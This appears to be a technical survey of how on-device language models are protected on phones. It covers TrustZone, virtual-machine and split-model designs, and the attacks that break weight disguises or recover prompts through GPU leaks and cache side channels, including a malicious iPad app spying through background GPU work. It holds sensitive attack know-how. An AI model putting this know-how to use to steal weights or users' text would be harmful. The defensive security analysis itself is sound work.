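Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM for language models with billions of parameters. It runs llama.cpp as a trusted app in the secure world and takes memory from Android only while the model needs it.

A simple version of this would make the user wait. For Llama 3 8B, preparing the model takes 11.6 seconds before it can start reading the prompt:

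- setting up llama.cpp and the tokenizer takes 2.3 seconds
- obtaining 8 GB of unbroken memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, because Linux has to move other programs' data out of the way
- decrypting the weights takes 0.9 seconds
- reading the file from storage accounts for most of the remaining time.

TZ-LLM loads most of the model's weights while the model is already computing. It can do this because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the weights needed next are always predictable. Suppose a model has four layers, and each takes one second to load and one second to compute. Loading everything first would take eight seconds, including the computation. If each layer after the first loads while the previous one is computing, the model finishes after five seconds, or four if the first layer is still in memory from the previous prompt.

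The fixed order also keeps the memory in one block. TZ-LLM loads the first layer at the start of the block and adds each new layer at the end. When Android needs memory back, TZ-LLM erases and releases the last layers first. The early layers, which the next prompt needs first, stay in place.

Android's file system reads the encrypted weights straight into the newly added memory. TZ-LLM then blocks the normal world from accessing this memory, decrypts the weights there and checks them against stored checksums, in case a hostile operating system has altered them. The decryption key is encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects.

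This works less well for mixture-of-experts models. The software can't predict which experts the router will choose, so TZ-LLM loads all of them, and the user may wait for weights that the prompt never uses.

### Sharing the NPU between two worlds

TZ-LLM runs the large matrix multiplications on the NPU, which Android apps also use, for example to recognise objects in photos. Giving each world its own full driver would let the two worlds take turns, but the driver would have to set up the NPU again at every handover, which takes 32 milliseconds on the RK3588. Even one handover per layer would add about a second per token for a model with 32 layers.

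Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the driver manages power, clock speed and the queue of waiting jobs, and has nothing to do with the data. They left those parts in Android and moved only the code that starts a job and handles its completion, about 1,000 lines, into the secure world.

When the model needs the NPU, the secure driver places an empty job in Android's queue. Once this job's turn comes, Android's driver calls the secure driver, which first blocks Android from the NPU's control registers. It then waits for any earlier job to finish before letting the NPU read protected memory, because an Android app's job that was still running could otherwise copy the weights.

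Android still schedules each job, so a hostile operating system could try to repeat jobs or run them in the wrong order. The secure driver numbers the jobs and rejects any that arrive out of sequence. Android can still delay or stop the model, which TZ-LLM is not designed to prevent.

### TZ-LLM's measured speed

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with an RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. It has phone-style hardware, including TrustZone and an NPU, but it isn't a phone. They ran TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights on three sets of realistic prompts. They measured the time to first token while other software kept the memory under heavy pressure, to show the worst case.

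| Compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure world, CPU only, no overlapped loading | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected, weights loaded from storage for each prompt | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected, weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two prompt sets, with an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third | 1.3–4.9% slower |

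The 90.9% improvement is less impressive than it looks because the slow version doesn't use the NPU, which alone can shorten the time to first token by up to 87.2%. The comparison with an unprotected model that also loads from storage better shows how much protection slows the model, since both versions use the NPU and overlap loading with computation.

Someone who chats with a model all day would probably keep the weights in memory, though, so the last row matters most for them. The prompts in the third set are short, so the model has little to compute while the weights load. TZ-LLM can shorten this wait by keeping some layers in protected memory, but this leaves less memory for other apps.

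Decoding is barely slower because the weights stay in protected memory until the reply is finished. TZ-LLM also had little effect on the speed of other apps. Sharing the NPU through it slowed image-recognition programs by at most 3.8% more than ordinary sharing did. Scores in Geekbench, a general speed test, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was loading and processing its prompt.

### ASGARD: a virtual machine for the model

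To avoid TrustZone's memory limits, ASGARD (Moon et al.) runs the network in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A small trusted program called a hypervisor uses the second layer of page tables to keep Android and the virtual machine apart, much as StrongBox does. ASGARD's hypervisor extends pKVM, which Google developed for Android.

The virtual machine can use scattered pages of memory, so Linux doesn't have to clear a single large block. It also runs its own copy of Linux with the manufacturer's unmodified NPU driver, whereas TZ-LLM needs a specially written driver for each type of NPU. But this adds more software that could contain a bug. Even after Moon and colleagues removed everything the network didn't need, the system image was 17.4 MB. They also added about 2,000 lines to a 12,000-line hypervisor, mainly to stop other devices on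 the chip from reading the virtual machine's memory.

A model's owner can encrypt the weights so that only a genuine copy of this virtual machine can decrypt them. This relies on remote attestation, in which the device proves cryptographically which software it is running. The virtual machine won't start on a phone whose owner has unlocked it to install other system software.

The tests again ran on real hardware, a Rockchip RK3588S chip running Android 13. MobileNetV1, an image-processing network, took 2.01% longer with protection than without it, including the time to transfer control of the NPU to the virtual machine and back.

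Interrupts caused larger delays in some networks. When the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform, it interrupts the CPU, and the signal has to pass through Android before it reaches the virtual machine. A small text-generating network caused so many interrupts that it ran 33.9% slower. Moon and colleagues rearranged the work so that the CPU could handle several such operations together, which cut the slowdown to 3.3%. In the end, the six networks they tested ran between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than their unprotected versions.

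These networks were far smaller than a chat model. The text generator used about 23 MB of memory, and the researchers timed only one generation step after a 16-token input. Llama 3 8B would need about 8 GB, and Android could not use that memory while the virtual machine held it. ASGARD has no equivalent of TZ-LLM's layer-by-layer loading, although the two look compatible.

Wang and colleagues decided against a second layer of page tables for TZ-LLM because it slows down ordinary apps whenever the model's weights are in protected memory, even if the model is idle. On their board, Geekbench tasks ran 2.0% slower on average and 9.8% slower at worst. A phone that already uses pKVM for other purposes would presumably have much of this slowdown anyway.

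### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

In 2021, Arm announced the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a successor to TrustZone's approach that adds two more worlds. The realm world holds protected virtual machines, and the root world holds the software that controls which memory belongs to which world. A table records the world of each small block of memory, typically 4 KB, and the processor checks the table at every access. The system can give a model more protected memory by changing table entries, without having to find one unbroken block, and TrustZone's limit of eight regions no longer applies.

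Arm CCA does not automatically protect work on a GPU, because devices can't read the memory of a realm (a protected virtual machine) by default. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2023), in *ACAI*, explain that an accelerator on the same chip, such as a phone's GPU, would have to check each of its memory accesses against the granule protection table. A realm could then share data with the GPU without copying it or encrypting it in software.

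ACAI mainly addresses separate accelerators in cloud servers. It creates an area of memory that the accelerator treats as normal memory but that ordinary software on the CPU can't access. Sridhara and colleagues tested it in Arm's software simulator, with a GeForce GTX 460 SE desktop card and a programmable chip attached to the computer running the simulator. The average overhead over unprotected programs was 0.7 times, compared with 49 times when the virtual machine and the accelerator encrypted everything they exchanged.

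The simulator counts instructions and can't measure how long a real chip would take. To estimate times, the researchers measured individual operations on an older Arm board without CCA and projected the rest. They warn that the results may not hold on real CCA hardware. The comparison between the two methods is probably reliable, since software encryption is slow on any chip, but it doesn't show how fast a language model would run on a phone.

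Two other designs suit phones better. *CAGE* applies StrongBox's idea to CCA, so that a protected virtual machine can use a GPU while the driver stays in the normal world. Deng and colleagues had already suggested using CCA's tables in this way. *GuaranTEE*, by Siby and colleagues, runs a neural network in a protected virtual machine on the user's device. Moon and colleagues objected in 2025 that nobody could deploy it because no CCA hardware existed yet. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described hardware for confidential virtual machines as unavailable on mobile devices.

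CCA also keeps one of TrustZone's weaknesses, which is that software in the realm world can read the normal world's memory. A company could therefore use its protected model to spy on the user's other apps, as could an attacker who exploits a bug in the model's software. Kuhne and colleagues fixed this in ASTER by giving CPU cores different tables depending on what they are running, so that a protected service and Android can't read each other's memory. They too had only a simulator to test their design on.

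### What each design stops

All of these systems are meant to withstand a hostile operating system, but they differ in what they keep from it and in how they treat other attacks:

| Threat | StrongBox | TZ-LLM | ASGARD | ACAI (CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system copies the weights | stopped if the weights are encrypted | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Leftover data in main memory | erased | erased | erased | erased |
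| Leftover data inside the accelerator | no clearing described | no clearing described | NPU reset | accelerator must start clean |
| Cache observation | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed |
| Physical access to memory chips | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | memory encryption |
| Hardware tested | real board | real board | real chip | simulator, with estimates from a board |

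The user's text is much less safe than the weights. In TZ-LLM and ASGARD, an ordinary Android app sends the prompt to the model and receives the reply. Someone who has taken over Android can read both without attacking the protected model. StrongBox accepts encrypted inputs, but a prompt typed on a phone passes through Android's keyboard before anything can encrypt it. Deng and colleagues suggest connecting a trusted camera directly to protected memory, and a chat model would similarly need a trusted keyboard and screen. Forough and colleagues note that an AI agent's stored memories and tools may also be outside the protected area, even when the model is inside it.

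StrongBox erases leftover data from buffers in main memory, but its clean-up doesn't cover the GPU's registers or local memory, and an Android app can use the GPU as soon as a protected kernel finishes. This may be harmless on Arm's Mali GPUs, since Arm says its GPUs showed no leak between programs in the LeftoverLocals tests. On a GPU like the Adreno in the Galaxy A52, which kept old register values, the same design would probably leak activations.

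TZ-LLM and ASGARD run the network on the NPU, so the GPU leaks don't apply directly. But an NPU also has registers and sometimes its own memory, which could also leak data. ASGARD's hypervisor resets the NPU whenever control of it changes, and it controls the reset mechanism itself so that Android can't fake a reset. The reset took negligible time. ASGARD also turns off the NPU's optional use of a separate on-chip memory. TZ-LLM uses an NPU from the same chip family but describes no reset, and adding one would be a sensible precaution.

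All of these papers exclude side channels from their threat models. This exclusion is easier to justify for a company's weights than for a user's text, because the side channels described above have recovered tokens but no exact weights. Android can measure how long each protected NPU job takes and, in TZ-LLM, how much memory each part of the model needs. These measurements could reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

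Protected memory stops the attack in which a spy program opens the same model file, because the spy can no longer share the memory that holds the decrypted embedding table. Prime+Probe might still work, because TZ-LLM runs part of the model on ordinary CPU cores, and Android programs may use the same caches. Android also schedules the model's threads, so a hostile operating system could pause the model right after a token lookup and check the cache before resuming it. The SLAC attack on Apple's M1 could not do this from an ordinary app.

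Such attacks have worked against trusted execution environments on servers. Hornetz and colleagues recovered exact questions from llama.cpp running inside TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. Their page-blocking method would be harder to use against ASGARD, since its hypervisor wipes any page that Android takes back from the virtual machine.

Physical access is a more serious gap when the phone's owner is the attacker. TrustZone doesn't encrypt main memory, so someone with the right equipment could read the weights from the memory chips. A cold-boot attack, for example, recovers data that remains in the chips briefly after the power goes off. CCA encrypts data on its way to memory, which should prevent such attacks. Until phones have CCA hardware, TrustZone can protect a model from a jailbroken Android, but an attacker with laboratory equipment could still extract the weights.

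## Splitting a model between protected memory and an open GPU

Protecting a whole language model takes gigabytes of protected memory and a trusted driver for the accelerator. Another approach needs less protected memory. It keeps a small secret part of the work in a trusted execution environment and runs the heavy arithmetic on an unprotected GPU. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found in *Slalom* that the non-linear steps in between, such as setting negative numbers to zero, took only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network.

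The device's owner can read everything the GPU receives, and if the GPU leaks data between processes, another process running on it can read some of it too. The protected side must therefore send the GPU only data that is already public or that an attacker can't interpret.

### Masking the input

Slalom hides a layer's input *x* from the GPU. The protected side picks a list of random numbers *r*, called a mask, and sends *x* + *r*. The GPU multiplies this by the weight matrix *W* and returns

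(*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*

The protected side has already computed *rW*, which is possible because neither *r* nor *W* depends on the input. It subtracts *rW* to get *xW*, performs the non-linear step, and masks the result with new random numbers for the next layer.

Suppose *x* is (3, 5) and *W* has a single column, (2, 4). The correct answer is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. If the mask is (60, 99):

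- the protected side sends (63, 104), which becomes (63, 3)
- the GPU computes 63 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 138, which becomes 37
- *rW* is 60 × 2 + 99 × 4 = 516, which becomes 11
- the protected side computes 37 − 11 = 26.

The remainders are essential for secrecy. In ordinary arithmetic, a mask between 0 and 100 would leak information, because a masked value of 104 can only come from an input of at least 4. Modulo 101, that value becomes 3, which every possible input could have produced with exactly one mask, so it reveals nothing about the input. Very large masks would hide ordinary decimal numbers fairly well, but small values would then be lost to rounding. Slalom instead multiplies each number by 256, rounds it to a whole number and works modulo the prime 16,777,213. This reduced the accuracy of the tested networks by less than 0.5%.

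The protected side must also use a new mask each time. If the next input is (4, 5) and it reuses the mask, it sends (64, 3). An attacker who compares this with (63, 3) learns that the first number rose by one and the second stayed the same. If the model is a public language model, the attacker could compare such differences with the differences between rows of its embedding table, and might identify both tokens.

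Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA Titan XP card and Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment that protects part of an ordinary program. With masking, VGG16 ran 13 times faster than it did entirely inside SGX, and 10.7 times faster when the protected side also checked the GPU's results for tampering. These figures exclude the time to compute *rW*, which the researchers treated as preparation.

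The GPU still receives *W* itself, and Slalom isn't designed to hide it. The method could therefore suit someone who wants to keep a prompt private while running a public model, but not a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

### Hiding some of the layers

DarkneTZ, a design from 2020, protects weights by running a network's last layers in TrustZone and the rest outside it. Other designs hide the first layers, a random selection of layers or the largest weights. They all rely on the exposed part being of little use to an attacker.

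*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption against an attacker with a public model. Companies often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on their own data. The attacker takes the same public model, copies in every weight exposed on the GPU, and keeps the public values for the hidden weights. The attacker then trains this mixture on the protected model's answers to a small number of queries.

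The researchers tried this on three image-recognition networks with four sets of images each. They compared the stolen copy's accuracy with that of a copy made when the whole model was hidden. The table includes their own design, TEESlice.

| Design | What it hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to hiding everything | Example: ResNet18 on ten types of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 4.28× | 95.9% |
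| DarkneTZ | last layer | 3.92× | 87.6% |
| Serdab | first four layers | 4.03× | 93.9% |
| Magnitude | largest 1% of weights | 3.91× | 89.9% |
| SOTER | random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 3.76× | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 4.28× | 91.6% |
| TEESlice | separately trained parts | 1.23× | 31.4% |
| Whole model protected | everything | 1.00× | 19.9% |

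Hiding a few layers made little difference, because fine-tuning had spread the effects of the company's private training across all the weights. Four of the designs let the developer choose how much to hide. To match the security of hiding the whole model, these designs had to move an average of 82% to 95% of the arithmetic into protected memory, which removes most of the reason for splitting the model.

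The amount of the model that needed protection also varied unpredictably. For AlexNet, hiding the last 39% of the network's arithmetic was enough with one set of images, but another set required hiding all of it. A developer would have to attack each new model to find out how much to protect.

### Training the secret part separately

TEESlice splits the model before private training starts. A public model, called the backbone, stays unchanged. The company adds small connecting layers, called slices, and trains only those on its private data. It then removes the least useful slices one by one, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The GPU runs the backbone's matrix multiplications, and the protected side runs the slices and the non-linear steps.

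An attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets only weights that anyone can download. TEESlice masks the data passing between the GPU and protected memory the same way Slalom does, because someone who saw enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could probably work out its weights.

On average, the protected side did 4.95% of the arithmetic. On a desktop computer with SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for the same networks running entirely inside SGX and 103 to 495 with no protection. A faster GPU would barely speed it up, because the GPU accounted for less than 3% of TEESlice's running time. Data transfer took 36%, the slices 40% and the non-linear steps 21%.

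Zhang and colleagues also protected BART, a language model, on three text-classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% when the whole model was hidden and 81.5% with no protection. BART is much smaller than current chat models, and these tasks did not involve generating text.

One proposal for larger models is to use LoRA, a common method that leaves a public model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Suppose a public matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and LoRA adds the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. The secret part has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the public matrix's 16.8 million. This would fit much more easily into protected memory, but it helps only companies that build on a public model, because a company that trained its model from scratch has no public weights to put on the GPU.

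### Disguising the weights

Masking a matrix is harder than masking an input. If the protected side sent *W* + *R* for a random matrix *R*, the GPU would return *xW* + *xR*. The protected side would then have to subtract *xR*, which it can't compute in advance because *x* is different every time. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing *xR* for a fully random matrix takes as much work as computing *xW* without the GPU.

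Designers have therefore used disguises that are easier to undo, such as shuffling the columns of *W* or multiplying each column by a secret number. *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, showed that five such schemes leave a strong clue. The numbers in a column define a direction, like an arrow. Shuffling and rescaling don't change that direction, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly.

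Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (5, 0.1). The protected side doubles both columns and swaps them, so the GPU receives (10, 0.2) and (6.2, 8). Because (6.2, 8) points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), an attacker can tell that the columns were swapped. The attacker can then estimate the secret multipliers by training their copy of the model on a few of the protected model's answers.

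The paper also proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret list of numbers, *v*, to each column. This changes the columns' directions, and the protected side only needs to compute the product of *x* and *v* to correct the GPU's answer.

About a year after ArrowCloak appeared, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to break it. ArrowCloak pushes every arrow along the same line. That line is by far the strongest pattern in the disguised matrix, so a standard calculation can find it. An attacker who looks straight along the line no longer sees the pushes, and can compare the arrows with the public model's arrows from the same angle.

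The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns across six models without querying any of them. Three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94% to 99.5% of inputs. Recovering BERT-base, a small language model, took 11.5 seconds on a server processor. An attacker could copy the disguised weights from a phone and do the same analysis elsewhere.

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had expressed ArrowCloak in a form resembling that problem but hadn't shown that breaking ArrowCloak would solve it, which their claim required.

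An obvious repair is to shift the columns of the weight matrices in many secret directions instead of one. In a test on BERT-base, whose columns mostly have 768 numbers, the rebuilt model still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time with 64 directions, and 48% of the time with 512. But undoing 512 shifts takes the protected side about as much arithmetic as running all the protected matrix multiplications itself.

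### One attack on many disguises

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, disguise weights with some combination of four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, altering a small share of the entries, and adding a mask with a simple structure. Their attack, Collapse, undoes any combination of these.

Many schemes change their secret keys regularly so that an attacker can't learn much about any one disguise. But the weights underneath stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of them. Collapse exploits this by lining up the columns of at least four copies and using the differences to remove the added masks. It then compares the result with the public model and trains it on at most 1% as much data as the original training set.

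The researchers tested an image model and three language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Against ArrowCloak, the stolen copies were 90.3% accurate on average. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same training data reached 62.5%.

Zhou and colleagues propose a disguise that mixes the rows and combines several original columns into each disguised column. Collapse did no better against it on average than an attacker who ignored the disguised weights, though in one test the stolen copy was 1.31 times as accurate as that attacker's. The researchers ran Collapse unchanged and do not claim that the disguise would withstand an attack designed for it. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, a company should not rely on it yet.

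### Reusing a short list of masks

Slalom needs a new *rW* for every input, which takes a lot of preparation. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which some systems prepare a small fixed set of secret masks at startup, along with the *rW* for each. For each input, they then add the stored masks together in random proportions instead of generating new ones.

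Such masks look random but can vary in only a few directions. Suppose the system has one stored mask, (2, 3), and multiplies it by a random number *c*. The input (3, 5) becomes (3 + 2*c*, 5 + 3*c*). Three times the first number minus twice the second is always

3(3 + 2*c*) − 2(5 + 3*c*) = −1

whatever *c* is, so the mask no longer hides that combination of the inputs. To find the direction (2, 3), an attacker only has to submit the same input twice and subtract one masked version from the other. With more stored masks, the attacker needs more samples, but an input of 4,096 numbers still has thousands of combinations that a small set of masks can't hide.

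Forough and colleagues report that the attack recovered the secret shuffling and the weights of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, and that it also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. The straightforward fix is to return to independent masks and prepare *rW* separately for each.

### Splitting a language model on a phone

Independent masks are practical for an app that occasionally classifies a photo, but a chat model needs a new set for every token. For Llama 3 8B, the prepared values *rW* contain about 1.5 million numbers per token, or 6 MB at four bytes each. A 1,000-token conversation would need 6 GB.

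Preparing the masks takes almost as much arithmetic as running the model in protected memory without an accelerator. At the speed of the protected CPU on TZ-LLM's test board, preparing masks for 1,000 tokens would take more than five minutes. The phone could do this while charging. Zhang and colleagues note that the model's provider could do it instead, but the user would then have to download several gigabytes for each long conversation.

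Moving data between the two sides is a smaller problem. For each token, about 2.4 million numbers, or 9.4 MB, would cross the boundary. At ten tokens per second, that is 94 MB per second, which a phone's unified memory can easily handle. The number of exchanges is more of a concern. Each of the 32 layers needs four, because the non-linear steps and the attention calculation come between the matrix multiplications, and the output layer needs one more. If each of the 129 exchanges added a tenth of a millisecond, the delay would be 13 milliseconds per token. At one millisecond each, the delay would be 129 milliseconds, too long for the model to reach ten tokens per second.

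Masking also works badly for attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with the stored numbers for earlier tokens. Both sides of this multiplication are secret. If the protected side masks a current value *a* with *r* and a stored value *b* with *s*, the GPU returns

(*a* + *r*)(*b* + *s*) = *ab* + *as* + *rb* + *rs*

Attention multiplies two matrices, *a* and *b*, that both depend on the input. If the protected side hides them with random masks *r* and *s*, the GPU computes (*a* + *r*)(*b* + *s*) = *ab* + *as* + *rb* + *rs*. The protected side must remove the last three terms to recover *ab*, but it can compute only *rs* in advance. Removing *as* and *rb* takes at least as much work as computing *ab* directly, so the protected side might as well do the attention step itself.

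Protected memory would then need room for the stored conversation, which takes about 131 KB per token for Llama 3.1 8B. TrustZone's usual 10 to 32 MB would hold only 80 to 250 tokens, even with nothing else in it. Forough and colleagues describe a system with this limit, which processes the stored conversation in TrustZone. A phone could keep the data encrypted in ordinary memory, but it would have to decrypt all of it for every new token. At the speed at which TZ-LLM decrypted weights, a 1,000-token conversation would add about 15 milliseconds to each new token.

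Hiding whole layers, as DarkneTZ does, would need very few exchanges. But one ordinary layer of Llama 3 8B has about 218 million weights, and the output layer has 525 million. At one byte per weight, both are far too large for TrustZone's usual memory.

Weight disguises need less protected memory, but they were slow in the published tests. Zhou and colleagues measured one of BERT-base's 12 blocks with a 768-token input, using a prototype that ran Python inside a trusted execution environment. With their new disguise, the block took 903 milliseconds, including about 5 on the GPU, 447 to undo the disguise and 312 to transfer data. Better software would reduce these times, but most of the time would still be spent outside the GPU, much of it on computation in the trusted execution environment.

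TZ-LLM, by contrast, protected all of the weights and slowed decoding by less than 5%. If the secure world can use a phone's NPU, protecting the whole model is probably better. Splitting makes more sense for small networks, or for a lightly customised public model on a device whose accelerator the secure world can't control.

### What a program listening on the GPU would still get

The designs differ in what they leave for a co-resident process that reads leftover data on the GPU:

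| Design | Activations on the GPU | Weights on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | masked | all readable |
| DarkneTZ | readable outside the hidden layers | readable outside the hidden layers |
| TEESlice | masked | only the public backbone |
| ArrowCloak | inputs readable, results disguised | disguised, but recoverable |
| Reused masks | masked, but partly recoverable | disguised, but recoverable |

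Slalom or TEESlice would prevent the LeftoverLocals attack from recovering the reply. The listener would capture a masked version of the output layer's input, and multiplying that by the public weights would give meaningless scores.

With DarkneTZ, an attacker could capture the activations just before they enter the layers in protected memory. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker could run those activations through the public model's last layers. The output would contain errors but might still be readable.

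ArrowCloak may not help the user at all, because the GPU still multiplies the real input by the disguised weights. If it does this for the output layer, the attacker gets the same activations as in the original attack. The attacker no longer has the exact output matrix, but the public model's version is probably close enough to recover much of the reply. The newer disguise by Zhou and colleagues also mixes the numbers in the input, but it mixes them the same way until the keys change, so it is weaker than a new mask for every token.

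The weights are safer from a co-resident process than from the device's owner. The attacks on disguised weights start from complete matrices, and Collapse needs several versions of each. A co-resident process that captures at most 2% of a model in one pass would struggle to collect them.

Masking also leaves the GPU's activity visible. In a mixture-of-experts model, the protected side would have to send the GPU a list of which experts to run for each token, so an attack like MoEcho could still recover some of the text.

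## What Apple, Android and Windows devices provide today

Most of the protected designs described so far exist only as research prototypes. Someone who installs a chat model on an ordinary phone or laptop in late 2026 has to rely on the protections built into the operating system, the GPU driver and the chip.

### Apple's documented protections

On iPhones and iPads, every third-party app runs in a sandbox. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, an app can't read files stored by other apps except through a service the system provides. This should block the attack through a shared model file, but the sandbox doesn't stop an app from timing its own memory accesses.

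Apple's *Direct memory access protections for Mac computers* covers hardware that reads main memory without going through the CPU. On Macs with Apple's own chips, each such device has its own table of permitted addresses, and the system is designed to crash if a device tries to access any other address. But each table applies to a whole device, so it can't distinguish between two apps using the GPU. The GPU's own page tables have to keep those apps' memory separate.

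Neither page describes what happens to the GPU's registers, local memory or caches when it switches between apps, and the 2026 table of contents of Apple's security guide has no chapter on GPU isolation. The best public evidence on leftover data is therefore outside tests, which found leaks on the M1 and M2, and Apple's statement to CERT/CC that the M3 and A17 contain fixes for LeftoverLocals.

Apple is more explicit about the Neural Engine, its NPU. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, chips from the A14 and M1 onwards use the Neural Engine for both face recognition and ordinary apps. A hardware controller resets the Neural Engine's state every time it switches between the two, and the face data has its own encrypted range of memory. Such a reset would stop a leftover-data attack, but Apple promises it only for switches to and from the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards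 biometric data, and not for switches between ordinary apps, such as from a chat app to a photo editor.

Newer chips also make driver flaws harder to exploit. Apple lists a Secure Page Table Monitor, which does not depend on trusting the operating system's kernel, for the A15, M2 and later chips. The A19 and M5 add Memory Integrity Enforcement, which combines memory tagging with safer memory allocation. Tagging alone does not guarantee protection, since the Mali attack on the Pixel 8 bypassed it. Neither Apple feature is designed to stop attackers from measuring cache activity.

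### Background GPU work on iPhones and iPads

The LeftoverLocals listener was much less of a threat on phones because the app running it had to be on screen. Apple's rule on this was once strict, and its *Fundamental Metal Concepts* (2016) warned that the system would terminate any app that tried to run GPU commands in the background. Later versions of iOS rejected the commands with a permission error, and Apple's *GPU devices and work submission* still points developers to instructions for pausing GPU use before an app leaves the screen.

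iOS 26 and iPadOS 26 introduced an exception. Apple's *Finish tasks in the background* explains that an app can continue a task, such as exporting a file, after the user switches to another app. The user must start the task with a tap or gesture, and the system shows its progress and lets the user cancel it. On supported devices, an app with the right entitlement, a signed permission that the app can't change, can also use the GPU during the task.

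Few iPhones and iPads seem to support background GPU work. Developers learned in 2025 that support was limited to iPads with an M3 chip or better, and in early 2026 the iPhone 15 Pro and 16 Pro still reported the feature as unavailable.

iOS 27 extended the idea to app intents, which are actions that Siri, a shortcut or a widget can start without opening the app. These normally have 30 seconds to finish in the background. Apple's *LongRunningIntent* describes how they can now run longer if they report progress regularly, and gives machine learning as one possible use. An Apple engineer quoted in *App Intents are Limited to Thirty Seconds* added that such intents can use the GPU on supported devices, without specifying which ones.

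| Device | Background apps in general | Background GPU work |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | suspended by default, with limited exceptions | unavailable on the models developers tested up to early 2026 |
| iPad with M3 or later | suspended by default, with limited exceptions | possible during a task the user started |
| Mac | no time limit on background tasks | possible |
| Android phone | limited by the system | Trail of Bits could not get it to work in 2023 |
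| Windows laptop | ordinary desktop programs keep running | possible |

An app that spies through the GPU on an Apple tablet may therefore no longer need to be on the screen. If someone taps "Export" in a malicious video editor on an iPad and then opens a chat app, the editor can keep sending kernels to the GPU while the chat model runs. The progress display would not reveal the spying, because the editor supplies the title and progress figures and could really be exporting a video at the same time.

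Apple warns that background tasks may get a lower quality of service than the app on the screen, so a listener that has to run after every token would probably miss some tokens. The system can also end a background task early, and it asks the user whether to continue if progress is slower than expected.

The iPads known to allow this also have M3 or later chips, which contain the LeftoverLocals fix. Timing attacks are still possible on them, and the register leak may be too, because it is unclear which generation of Apple chip first fixed it. An iPhone app can use the same kind of task to get CPU time, and the basic form of SLAC needs nothing more, but nobody has tried SLAC on an iPhone.

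### Which processor runs Apple's own models

In June 2026, Apple announced two language models that run on its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple says both are built for its own chips, but the announcement doesn't specify whether they run on the GPU, the Neural Engine or both.

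*Core AI*, a developer's guide to Apple's new framework of that name, reports that Apple presents the framework as the one behind its own on-device models. Core AI can use the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine, so the user can't easily tell which of the leaks described earlier might apply to a particular request.

The larger model's design could make attacks like MoEcho harder. MoEcho relied on the router choosing new experts for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses its experts when it reads the prompt and reselects them only periodically during the reply, so an attacker would get far fewer clues. But each choice may involve copying a large block of weights from storage into memory, which could be easier to detect than a router's choice inside the GPU.

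A system model can also help an attacker if several apps share one copy of it. SLAC requires the attacker to make the victim's copy of the model look up known tokens, and a spy app could do this with its own harmless prompts. However, an Apple engineer explained in the developer forum thread *On Performance & Backgrounding* that the system schedules requests to Apple's on-device model and that apps cannot influence the scheduling.

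### Android

Android gives every app its own Linux user ID, which the operating system uses to keep apps' files and memory apart. As on an iPhone, this should block the model-file attack. But apps can still use the GPU, because they need it to draw on the screen. The driver and the chip determine what an app can read from the GPU, and the Adreno phones that leaked data in 2023 were running Android's normal app sandbox.

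Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, runs in a system service called AICore, which receives prompts from apps and returns the replies. AICore follows the principles of Private Compute Core, a part of Android that processes sensitive data without direct access to the internet. Google says AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the prompt or reply afterwards. These promises cover which software can access the text and where it can go, but not whether an accelerator clears its registers or local memory between requests.

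Google's developer interface for Gemini Nano accepts requests only from the foreground app, which makes profiling harder than with Ollama's open local server.

Android has offered protected virtual machines, the technology that ASGARD extends, since Android 13 in 2022. A small model could in principle run on the CPU inside one, but a chat model of useful size would be slow without an accelerator.

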